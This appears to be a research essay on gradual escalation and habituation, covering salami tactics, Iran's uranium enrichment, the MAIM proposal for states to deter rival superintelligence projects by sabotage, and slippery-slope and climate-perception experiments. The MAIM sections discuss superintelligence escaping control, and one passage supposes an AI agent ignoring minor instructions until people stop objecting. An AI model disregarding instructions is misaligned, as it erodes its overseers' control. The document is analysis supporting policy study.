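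Becker argues in *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts* that states now escalate gradually largely to avoid being blamed as aggressors. The early moves look accidental or trivial, and a defender who hits back hard may look like the one who started it. News organizations prefer novelty, so a long, low-level dispute gets less coverage and comes to seem inevitable, which weakens condemnation. This is incremental normalization among outsiders, and it happens even though the stigma against open aggression is already strong, because that stigma changes the form aggression takes without ending it.

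Russia's conduct in Ukraine offers a rough comparison. Its seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought limited sanctions, while its full-scale invasion in 2022 brought far heavier ones, along with large Western arms deliveries to Ukraine. The size of the step probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because anger left over from 2014 may also have strengthened the 2022 reaction.

The outcome also depends on the defender. In *Slice that Salami!*, Farley thinks the tactic works best against a coalition whose members are unsure how committed the others are, and that it can end in catastrophe if the opponent wants an excuse to fight. In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argues that clear declarations don't solve the problem of faits accomplis and that tripwires are often the best tool. A tripwire is a small force, like the Western garrison in West Berlin, whose presence means that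 an intruder can't advance without attacking a major power's soldiers. It creates a clear line on ground that otherwise has no obvious stopping point. Altman notes that deploying a tripwire can also provoke the opponent.

### Iran's enrichment as a test

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. Centrifuges can produce anything in between, so no natural point separates a civilian programme from a military one. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries set one by negotiation. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, limit its stockpile to 300 kilograms and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for relief from sanctions.

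President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and then began to exceed them.

| Date | Iran's step | What came before it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Enriches to about 4.5 percent and exceeds the stockpile limit | US withdrawal and sanctions | Protests, more US sanctions, and in January 2020 a formal European complaint under the agreement |
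| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent | The killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist | European protests, then indirect talks with the United States from April |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent | Sabotage at the Natanz plant, which Iran blamed on Israel | European governments express grave concern, and the talks continue |
| 2021 to mid-2025 | Builds up more than 400 kilograms at 60 percent | Talks stall in 2022 | Critical votes at the IAEA and further sanctions |
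| June 2025 | Announces no higher level | An IAEA finding that Iran had breached its obligations | Israel attacks, and the United States joins in nine days later |

The enrichment percentages are a poor guide to how much work each step takes. Most of the work comes early, when the centrifuges remove the bulk of the unwanted isotope. At 3.67 percent, more than half the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done; at 20 percent, roughly nine-tenths is done, and at 60 percent, nearly all of it. The rise from 20 to 60 percent therefore added much less work than the rise from 4.5 to 20 percent, even though it looked enormous and alarming.

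Iran's conduct differs in some ways from that of Schelling's intruder. The government announced its steps, called them reversible and presented them as an answer to the US withdrawal, so they were partly a bid for sanctions relief. Its opponents also resisted, with sanctions and, according to Iran, sabotage. But for almost six years nobody openly attacked the enrichment plants, and enrichment to 60 percent became the status quo. When inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent in early 2023, Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, much as Schelling's intruder would, and no attack followed.

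Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. These were the first open attacks on the enrichment plants, so they show what ended the long tolerance of Iran's enrichment.

The IAEA's finding is a weak explanation for Israel's attack. The agency's board voted on 12 June that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, mainly over undeclared nuclear material and sites, some of it linked to work done decades earlier. Israel attacked the next day. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the vote can't have prompted the plan, although it made the attack easier to justify. Israel also said it had intelligence that Iran was working on a weapon, but US intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

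The size of the stockpile explains more. By the IAEA's measure, Iran had enough 60 percent uranium for about nine bombs if it enriched the material further, and Israel's leaders cited that number. But Iran already had enough for one bomb in 2022. If there was a cumulative threshold, it was between one bomb's worth and nine, and no government had specified it.

The biggest change in the months before the attack was a drop in the losses Israel could expect from it. In the autumn of 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such a strike, and damaged Iran's air defences. The Assad government in Syria, an ally of Iran, fell that December. A 60-day period that Trump had set for negotiations ran out the day before the attack. In the inequality above, *F* had been rising for years, and this accumulated total gave Israel a motive to attack. The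 sharp drop in *c* then gave it an opportunity, which probably determined the date.

Strategic fear fits the record of responses to Iran's enrichment better than moral condemnation does. Israel's leaders justified the attack as a way to remove a threat to their country's existence. Other countries enrich uranium without disgrace, and European governments objected to the 60 percent level on the grounds that it had no credible civilian use. Much of the moral condemnation in June 2025 was directed at the attackers, and it came from Russia, China and many Muslim-majority countries, among others. The older stigma against nuclear weapons still mattered, because enrichment was frightening as a path to a bomb, which Iran always denied wanting.

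The diplomacy of that spring also supports Schelling's point about limits. After years of argument over percentages, US negotiators demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, and Iran refused. Zero was the only limit that could not be eroded in small steps.

The strikes did not restore the old limit. In September 2025, the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 agreement came back into force, and in November the IAEA said it could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

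### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for states to restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

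Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying, then secretly degrade training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort strike them physically or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that expects this won't try to build superintelligence. They think large powers are already in this situation, and that clear communication and inspections could make it more stable.

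MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens interference before a project is finished rather than punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and instead compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. As with uranium enrichment, a state that means to act early has to recognize a dangerous project while it still looks like an ordinary one.

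A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but if the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually, it is unclear which development China should treat as one too many. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". They add that governments currently regard training AI models as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous, and that MAIM requires this judgment to be reversed. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how the leading country might add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that its rival never sees a sudden change that would prompt it to act.

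### Which red lines might hold

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development runs fully autonomously rather than with AI assisting people. Their example is an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival had such a fleet designing the next generation of AI. Some AI companies' policies also include thresholds for automated research.

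*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them require that a state can't reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the line, that others can see it cross, and that everyone knows where the line is. MIRI argues that the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly until research is automated, and that by then a rival might have too little time to respond. Monitoring is also circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

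Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about time by saying that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. That may be right, but it doesn't solve the slicing problem. "Fully autonomous" is in a sense one of Schelling's all-or-none limits, but it draws the line at the last step rather than the first. The nuclear limit forbids any use, however small, while a ban on full automation permits everything up to the removal of the last human researcher. A project could keep a few people signing off on decisions and deny that it had crossed the line. The recursion is therefore a useful description of what states should fear but a poor tripwire.

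Their second reply, that vague lines can deter, is stronger. They point out that no rival has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack, even though Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Courts also enforce vague words like "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia probably flies fewer aircraft into NATO airspace than it would if it knew nobody would shoot, and that mild sabotage can show a rival where the limits are. Schelling's advice to be occasionally unreasonable rests on similar logic.

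The history of Iran's programme gives this reply mixed support. At the United Nations in 2012, Netanyahu drew an unusually exact line at roughly the amount of 20 percent enriched uranium needed for one bomb, and Iran kept its stock below it. After 2021 the threat was vaguer. Iran built up far more dangerous material, but US intelligence saw no decision to make a weapon. A vague threat may have deterred the final step without stopping the ones before it. That may not be enough for AI, where the last step could be quick and hard to see. Ambiguity also does little to help a stigma form, because the public can't condemn a breach it doesn't recognize, even if a government can act on private suspicion.

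Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that norms will adapt once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This example shows that strategic ideas can change greatly, which weakens any claim that present attitudes rule MAIM out. It is less convincing as a forecast, because people saw two cities destroyed and years of test explosions before they accepted nuclear deterrence, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. The reaction to the strikes on Iran suggests that many governments would still condemn an attack on data centres, even if they feared the AI inside.

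MIRI proposes drawing the lines much earlier, around the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. This removes much of the visibility problem, because other states can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge what a model can do, but it also means giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. The quantities are still continuous, so whatever number of chips is permitted, a state can ask why it should not have a few more.

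An arbitrary ceiling can still work if the parties write it down. Nothing in physics makes 3.67 percent special, but once Iran had accepted that ceiling, everyone could see when it went over and by how much. That is the strongest argument for MIRI's approach. Iran's record also shows the approach's limits, because the breach was plain from the first day, yet other countries mostly protested and imposed sanctions until Israel saw a chance to strike at less risk.

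MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, and developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier copy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delaying a rival and raising its costs is still worthwhile, and that a rival which continues regardless reveals its intentions. Delaney puts the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will delay US superintelligence by at least six months at about 25 percent, the product of three rough estimates: 70 percent that China would expect to be disempowered, 60 percent that it would then act, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. The estimates are his own judgments, and he also assumes they are largely independent. All three concern what governments would fear and risk, so they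 could hold even if nobody thought building superintelligence was wrong.

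## Experiments on gradual and sudden wrongdoing

Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested whether people accept wrongdoing more easily when it grows in small steps. Some of their experiments measure conduct, testing whether people cheat more if they start small. Others measure judgment, testing whether observers object less when someone else's conduct worsens slowly. Researchers call both the "slippery-slope effect", but a person can gradually start cheating and still think cheating is wrong. Stigma depends on what observers condemn, so the experiments on judgment are directly relevant to it. The experiments on conduct are more relevant to how people inside an AI company might come to do things they would once have refused.

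### Watchdogs and a jar of pennies

In the experiment closest to the argument about stigma, Gino and Bazerman (2009, *When misconduct goes unnoticed*) showed 76 people, most of them students, photographs of a jar of pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

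The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Everyone then judged six estimates of about $14. Participants approved 52 percent of these after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the sudden jump.

The watchdogs had a slight motive to approve estimates that were too high. They received 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, which cost them $5 if the estimate was too high. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them 50 cents on average. Three more studies varied the task or the payments.

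| Study | Participants | What the watchdogs earned | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of approved estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same, but they judged only two inflated estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 148 | Half had the same terms as in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | (as above) | Half received a flat fee | 31% | 16% |
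| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

Study 4 is the most relevant to members of the public who have no stake in a company's success, because its participants earned money only by being right. The gradual rise still made them miss more of the inflated estimates, but they rejected about four-fifths.

A watchdog might approve a bad estimate without noticing that it is bad, or might notice and let it pass. Gino and Bazerman thought that failing to notice was at least part of the explanation. At the end of Study 2, participants estimated the money themselves, with payment for accuracy. The average guess was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the sudden one. The gradual rise had apparently distorted what people saw, but not by enough to account for the approvals, since $14 is still 26 percent more than $11.14. In Study 3, participants completed word fragments such as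 "FR _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "frame". Those who had seen the sudden rise produced slightly more words about wrongdoing than those who had seen the gradual one, 1.34 on average against 0.96.

The sudden jump did not alarm people for long. In Study 1, only 3 percent of the sudden-jump group approved the first inflated estimate, but 37 percent approved the sixth. This resembles the brief reaction to a jump in the baseline model. In the gradual group, approvals rose from 26 to 61 percent between the first $14 estimate and the next, although the two were practically identical. The paper suggests that people may lose sensitivity when violations repeat. But this group had already judged seven estimates outside the 10 percent limit, so it is unclear why its sensitivity would fall so much in that one round.

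### Doubts about the data

These results would be good evidence for incremental normalization if they were reliable. Francesca Gino, the paper's first author, was a prominent researcher on dishonesty at Harvard Business School. *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, recounts that the school investigated her work and concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025. Gino denies fabricating data, and the penny study is not one of the four papers.

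Some of Gino's 148 co-authors decided to compile a public record of where the data in their joint papers came from. The effort was announced on Data Colada, the research blog that published evidence of fraud in four of her papers. The entry on the penny study, Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, includes answers from Max Bazerman, her only co-author on that paper. He reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the files needed to reproduce the results.

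In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement does not give the replication's size or numerical results, and no independent team seems to have published another. According to FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, researchers also failed to replicate part of a different paper by Gino, Bazerman and Lisa Shu, on how irrelevant details affect judgments of unethical behaviour.

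None of this proves that anyone invented the penny data. The paper also contains at least one apparent error that could be an honest mistake. Its main test of approvals in Study 2 counts 200 decisions, but 74 people making two decisions each would produce 148. The gap between the groups would still be large with the right count. But readers can't check the data, the one known replication failed, and one of the two authors has disowned the findings. The experiment that best fits the argument about stigma should therefore carry very little weight, even though later papers still cite it.

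### Auditors and shifting standards

Participants in the penny study acted out roughly what auditors do. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, gave real auditors a case in which an executive had to decide whether to misreport a company's earnings. In some versions, a minor rule violation preceded the decision. The auditors did not react to this slippery slope, but they did see a higher risk of fraud when the company's chief financial officer treated staff unkindly and was aggressive about earnings.

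The experiment failed to find an effect, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The escalation was also short. The earlier violation was minor and harmless to investors, so the auditors were not watching accounts deteriorate over many years. Still, the result counts against the idea that professional observers automatically go easier on misconduct that started small. It suggests that they respond to other signs, such as the character of the person in charge.

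People's standards can also shift without anyone trying to mislead them. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Science, 2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6 percent, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to be consistent.

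Levari and colleagues found the same thing in social judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants acted as a review board and decided which proposed studies scientists could run. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The argument about AI depends on the opposite case, in which questionable acts become more common. Suppose a judge condemns the worst fifth of the acts they have recently seen (the numbers here are invented). If two acts in ten are borderline and the rest are harmless, the judge condemns both borderline acts. If four in ten are borderline, the judge condemns only two of them. If two in ten are serious, the judge condemns those two and none of the borderline acts. Similarly, people might criticize an AI agent for ignoring a minor instruction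 while this is unusual, but say nothing once it happens daily.

Someone who ranks each act against the others, though, always condemns the worst of them, whereas the doubters predict that eventually nobody will object to anything. A shifting standard would lead people to tolerate many things they once condemned, but they could still stigmatize whatever stood out as extreme. The same mechanism could also make the public stricter, because people might start to object to smaller failures if developers eliminated most serious ones.

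The evidence for the prediction is also incomplete. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. But in the experiments on faces and research proposals, they only made the bad cases rarer. It is reasonable to expect moral standards to loosen when bad cases multiply, but these experiments did not test it. They also changed how often participants met a given kind of case, without making the cases themselves steadily worse.

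Some observers may treat a minor misdeed as a sign of worse to come, rather than getting used to small steps. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023) studied such slippery-slope perceptions in judgments of moral character in *On the Highway to Hell*. Such observers resemble the defender facing salami tactics, who fights over a small loss because others might follow.

### Whether small misdeeds lead to larger ones

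*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that provide the best-known support for a slippery slope in people's own conduct. In one, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers work out afterwards who had taken too much.

One group of students could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another got nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per correct answer. For the gradual group, the rate rose from $0.25 to $1.00 and then to $2.50. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others. The students on constant pay had also had earlier chances to cheat for money, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

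Welsh and colleagues think that people find excuses for a small theft and then apply them to a larger one. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, in which people set aside their own standards without giving them up. Participants cheated less when the researchers had them think beforehand about outcomes they wanted to avoid.

In another of their experiments, 92 people judged which side of a line had more dots, but one side paid better whether or not it was the correct answer. Over 50 rounds, the chances to gain by lying either became gradually more frequent or appeared only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data to see how many people ended up giving the better-paid answer every time. In the gradual group 26.1 percent did, compared with 6.5 percent in the abrupt group, which is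 12 people and 3 people if the groups were equal in size. A further experiment with 207 participants showed the same pattern. However, the gradual group in the 92-person experiment also had many more opportunities to cheat before the end, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

Data problems in this field go beyond the penny study. In 2021, a journal retracted a 2012 paper on honesty, co-authored by Dan Ariely, Gino and Bazerman, because it contained fabricated data. Ariely also denies fabricating the data. The reanalysis at least started from another team's results, and Reeck and Ariely have made available the data from their three experiments.

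A bribery game produced the opposite result. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for public contracts over five rounds. Some players could invite the official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then offer the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available immediately, according to the paper as quoted in Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*.

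Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the figure does not mean that 4.82 times as many people offered the bribe. If 20 percent had offered it by the gradual route, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.82 gives about 1.2, which corresponds to 55 percent of people offering the bribe.

Köbis's team found the same pattern in three more studies, including two with real money at stake. The researchers suggest that people can more easily keep a good opinion of themselves after one corrupt act than after two separate ones. Players in all four studies still rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

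These findings conflict less than they seem to. Players on the gradual route had to choose to bribe twice, so they had two chances to refuse. If 60 percent of people said yes each time, only 36 percent would reach the holiday, even if the banquet had no effect on their willingness to go further. In the maths experiment, people could cheat in the last round whether or not they had cheated earlier. Köbis and colleagues therefore showed that a series of small temptations can lead fewer people to serious wrongdoing than one large temptation does, but not that people who have given in to a small temptation become less likely to give in to a larger one.

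The 2020 accounting study also gave the earnings decision to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and to executive MBA students standing in for them. These participants were willing to misreport earnings when the chief financial officer was kind and relaxed about results, whether or not they had broken a minor rule first. A harsh boss did not make small violations more likely to lead to misreporting. Rose and colleagues conclude that many assumptions about the slippery slope should be questioned. However, the analysis for these participants also found an interaction, apparently meaning that the effect of the earlier violation depended on how the boss behaved.

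Small steps sometimes lead people to behave worse, though this depends heavily on how the steps are designed. Even when it happens, it does not seem to change what people think is wrong. Reeck and Ariely gave the dots task to 79 people and found that 22 of them ended up cheating on every trial where it paid. These 22 rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs. When asked about such cheating in general terms, they judged it about as harshly as everyone else did. With so few constant cheaters, the study could have missed a modest difference, and they did expect to feel less ashamed about stealing office paper. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who slide into misconduct have stopped disapproving of it.

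The same experiment tested a way to interrupt the slide into cheating. Some participants saw a running total of their earnings, and others saw a tally of how many times they had chosen each side. Of those who saw their earnings, 45 percent became constant cheaters, compared with 10 percent of those who saw the tally. Participants could have remembered their answers without the tally, but it made it hard to treat each answer as a separate event.

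### From the laboratory to years of AI releases

All sixteen rounds of the penny game took place in one sitting, whereas AI companies have released models over years. That gives people time to forget how things were at the start, and some users have grown up with chatbots, so habituation to AI could be stronger than in any laboratory experiment. But time also lets journalists, campaigners and courts assemble a record. The watchdogs in the penny study could not see one another and received no feedback until the end, while people who follow AI can compare notes and point out how much has changed. The effect of a simple tally on cheating suggests that such records could matter. However, participants in that experiment were looking at their own conduct, and a campaigner would have to persuade people to look at someone else's.

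Laboratory cheating also breaks a clear standard, which much of AI development lacks. Everyone in the penny study knew that an estimate had to be within 10 percent, and everyone in the dots task knew which answer was honest. These experiments can therefore help explain how people stop enforcing an existing norm, as when a company relaxes a written safety limit. They are much less informative about whether the public will create a new norm against building more powerful systems. An attempt to create one might fail without any habituation, simply because people see nothing wrong with a more capable product.

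The stakes in these experiments were small, and most participants were students. Reeck and Ariely acknowledge that their tasks involved small sums and the same kind of transgression repeated in quick succession, and that the slide might be less likely if the temptations varied or came further apart. AI releases are months apart and bring different abilities, so people may judge them as separate events. We also can't infer much from how people react to losing a dollar about how they would react to a technology they thought might take their job or endanger their family.

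Participants on the gradual path in the penny study saw every step. AI engineers see AI progress this way, but most voters do not. A person who saw only the first and last estimates in the study would have seen a jump from $10.01 to $14.03, as in the sudden version of the experiment.

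## How quickly people get used to unusual weather

People's reactions to weather provide evidence about habituation in everyday life, over years rather than minutes. The climate warms so slowly that each year resembles the last, much as each AI model resembles the one before it. But temperature records show the total change, so researchers can compare it with what people noticed.

In a 1995 article, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks of its youth as normal and measured losses from there. He called this "shifting baselines". If, hypothetically, stocks shrank by 20 percent in each of four generations, almost 60 percent of the fish would be gone, but no generation would have seen a loss of more than 20 percent. In a later essay in The Solutions Journal, Pauly applied the idea to how every generation judges the world around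 it. Baselines can shift this way even if no individual gets used to the change, because the people who remember the earlier state eventually retire and die.

Writers on climate often illustrate habituation with the false story of a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) warmed young bullfrogs by about 0.3°C a minute in a container with a loose lid. The fully hydrated frogs all left, and only some severely dehydrated ones stayed. A few experimenters in the 1870s reported that frogs stayed if the heating was slower still, but modern biologists reject the legend. Obradovich and Moore, in *The data is in. Frogs don’t boil. But we might*, keep the metaphor for humans, though they point out that slow change also gives economies and governments time to respond.

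### Measuring when weather stops being news

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, tested the metaphor on Twitter users. They collected all 2.18 billion posts with a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, used a program to pick out those containing words about weather, and counted these by county and week. They matched each count with that week's temperature and the temperatures in the same week of earlier years, all measured against the county's average for 1981–1990. They also controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users.

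The researchers had less than three years of posts, too short a period to show one person getting used to something over a decade, so they compared places with different histories. When two counties had equally cold weeks by the standards of the 1980s, people posted less about the cold in the county that had seen similar cold in recent years. After more than five years of cold 3°C below the old average, the cold no longer prompted extra posts. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although the estimates for heat are less precise and the effect was clear only in humid places.

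Moore and colleagues used the cold-weather results to estimate what people treat as normal. The baseline is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on the years from two to four:

baseline in year *y* = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

Here *T* is the temperature in a given year and the weights *w* add up to 1. If the temperature rises by the same amount every year, the gap between the present temperature and this baseline equals the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the weather in the baseline. With a rise of 0.05°C a year and an average age of four years, both chosen for illustration, the gap is 0.2°C. It is still 0.2°C after 80 years, when total warming has reached 4°C. A judge in the earlier arithmetic model who closed a quarter of the gap each year would end up equally far behind.

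The researchers made a similar calculation with 40 climate simulations of a century of high emissions. US temperatures were on average only slightly above the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years were cooler than people would have expected. The doubters predict the same pattern for AI.

Nobody has shown, however, that expectations about technology adjust at the same speed as expectations about weather. If they did, people in late 2026 would find today's AI systems extraordinary, because their baseline would be the AI of 2024 and earlier, including some years before ChatGPT existed.

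### Discomfort that people stopped mentioning

People might stop talking about extreme temperatures because they have adapted, perhaps by buying an air conditioner or warmer clothes. Or they might suffer as much as before but no longer find the temperatures surprising. To tell these explanations apart, Moore and colleagues used two programs to score how positive or negative the language was in posts that did not mention the weather.

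Extreme temperatures made people's language more negative, and this effect was still present after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. In Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia*, Frances Moore said "the temperatures are still making them kind of miserable."

So an observer who counted complaints would have wrongly concluded that people no longer minded. Someone could make the same mistake with AI by taking the lack of an outcry after each release as proof that the public is content. But low mood is different from disapproval, and the programs could not show whether people knew why they felt worse or thought anyone had done wrong. The programs are also a crude measure of mood and could have missed a partial recovery.

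The sociologist Aaron McCright raised other doubts in Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change’s Hotter Weather* (2019). Software misreads sarcasm, and Twitter users are not typical Americans. Moore and colleagues also did not account for how long people had lived in an area, even though someone who moved to Minnesota last year has a different idea of a normal January from someone who grew up there. News coverage may explain some of the posts, since journalists can tell people that a cold spell is extreme before they experience it. The researchers reply that media organizations wrote less than 5 percent of the posts in a sample they inspected, but accept that coverage could influence other people's posts.

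Concern about climate change grew while people were supposedly getting used to it, which is a bigger problem for the pessimistic reading. Surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, cited by Grist, found that the share of Americans worried about it rose by 16 percentage points in the five years after 2013, to nearly 70 percent. Among conservative Republicans, it rose from 14 to 32 percent. The geographer Peter Howe has found that people in 89 countries could tell that temperatures were rising. But he also thinks that beliefs often shape what people notice about the weather, so these perceptions may not match what they felt.

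Moore doesn't dispute this. She claims that experience of the weather will not persuade people on its own, and that most people rely more on other information. Scientists and journalists compare the present with a fixed starting point, so someone who has forgotten the winters of the 1980s can still learn that they were colder. But this knowledge has not made the issue urgent. In a Gallup poll before the 2024 US presidential election, climate change ranked near the bottom of 22 issues.

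### Making a gradual change look sudden

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating in most winters but now rarely does. As an undergraduate at the university there, Grace Liu interviewed residents and searched newspaper archives to reconstruct the history of the ice. She later worked with Rachit Dubey and others to find out whether people take warming more seriously when they see such a record.

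*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 participants. Some saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw a chart showing whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The underlying trends were equally strong, but those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. According to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, participants rated the impact on a fictional town at an average of 7.5 out of 10 with the lake record and 6.6 with the temperature graph. Data from real lakes produced a similar gap.

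The researchers report a Cohen's *d* of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The ends of the interval correspond to about 57 and 65 percent, so the effect is real but modest, and many people in the temperature group were more worried than many in the lake group.

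The 6.6 shows that people who saw only a gradual curve still thought the town had changed a good deal, probably because the graph put the early decades next to the recent ones. A resident who lived through those winters one at a time had no such comparison.

Liu and colleagues think a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up experiment with about 400 people, 73 percent of those who saw the lake record reported a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more on when the change happened. In both groups, people who reported a change rated the impact of climate change higher.

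A steady trend can look like a sudden break when its visible effect depends on a threshold. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below 0°C, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 2°C. As the long-term average rises from −6°C to −2°C, the share of winters in which the lake freezes falls from nearly all to about 84 percent. Another rise of the same size, to 2°C, reduces it to about 16 percent. Most of the visible loss therefore comes during a short part of a steady rise.

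The format may not fully explain the effect. People associate a frozen lake with skating and hockey, while an average temperature means little to most of them, so some of the effect could come from a sense of loss. *Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort might contribute, and that its researchers have not yet studied whether such charts lead people to act. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale programme told Grist that yes-or-no charts can convey urgency but usually lose some of the detail in the data.

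Some evidence suggests a similar effect outside the laboratory. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, compared a survey of 1,605 Americans with local temperatures in 2022. They counted the days that were hotter than any previous reading for the same place and date. Whether a hot day breaks a record depends partly on luck. Three days at 100°F in Philadelphia would break no records in the first week of July but three in the last week. Nobody can feel the difference between a record and a near miss, yet people in counties with more records were more likely to say that excessive heat had become worse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Experiencing record breaking heat days affects perception of weather trends*, Albarracín attributes this to "the big red stamp that says 'record-breaking'".

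But the effect was tiny. Each record day moved the average answer by 0.008 points on a five-point scale, for a total of about 0.06 points for someone who experienced the average number of records. Record days also had no significant effect on whether people believed in climate change.

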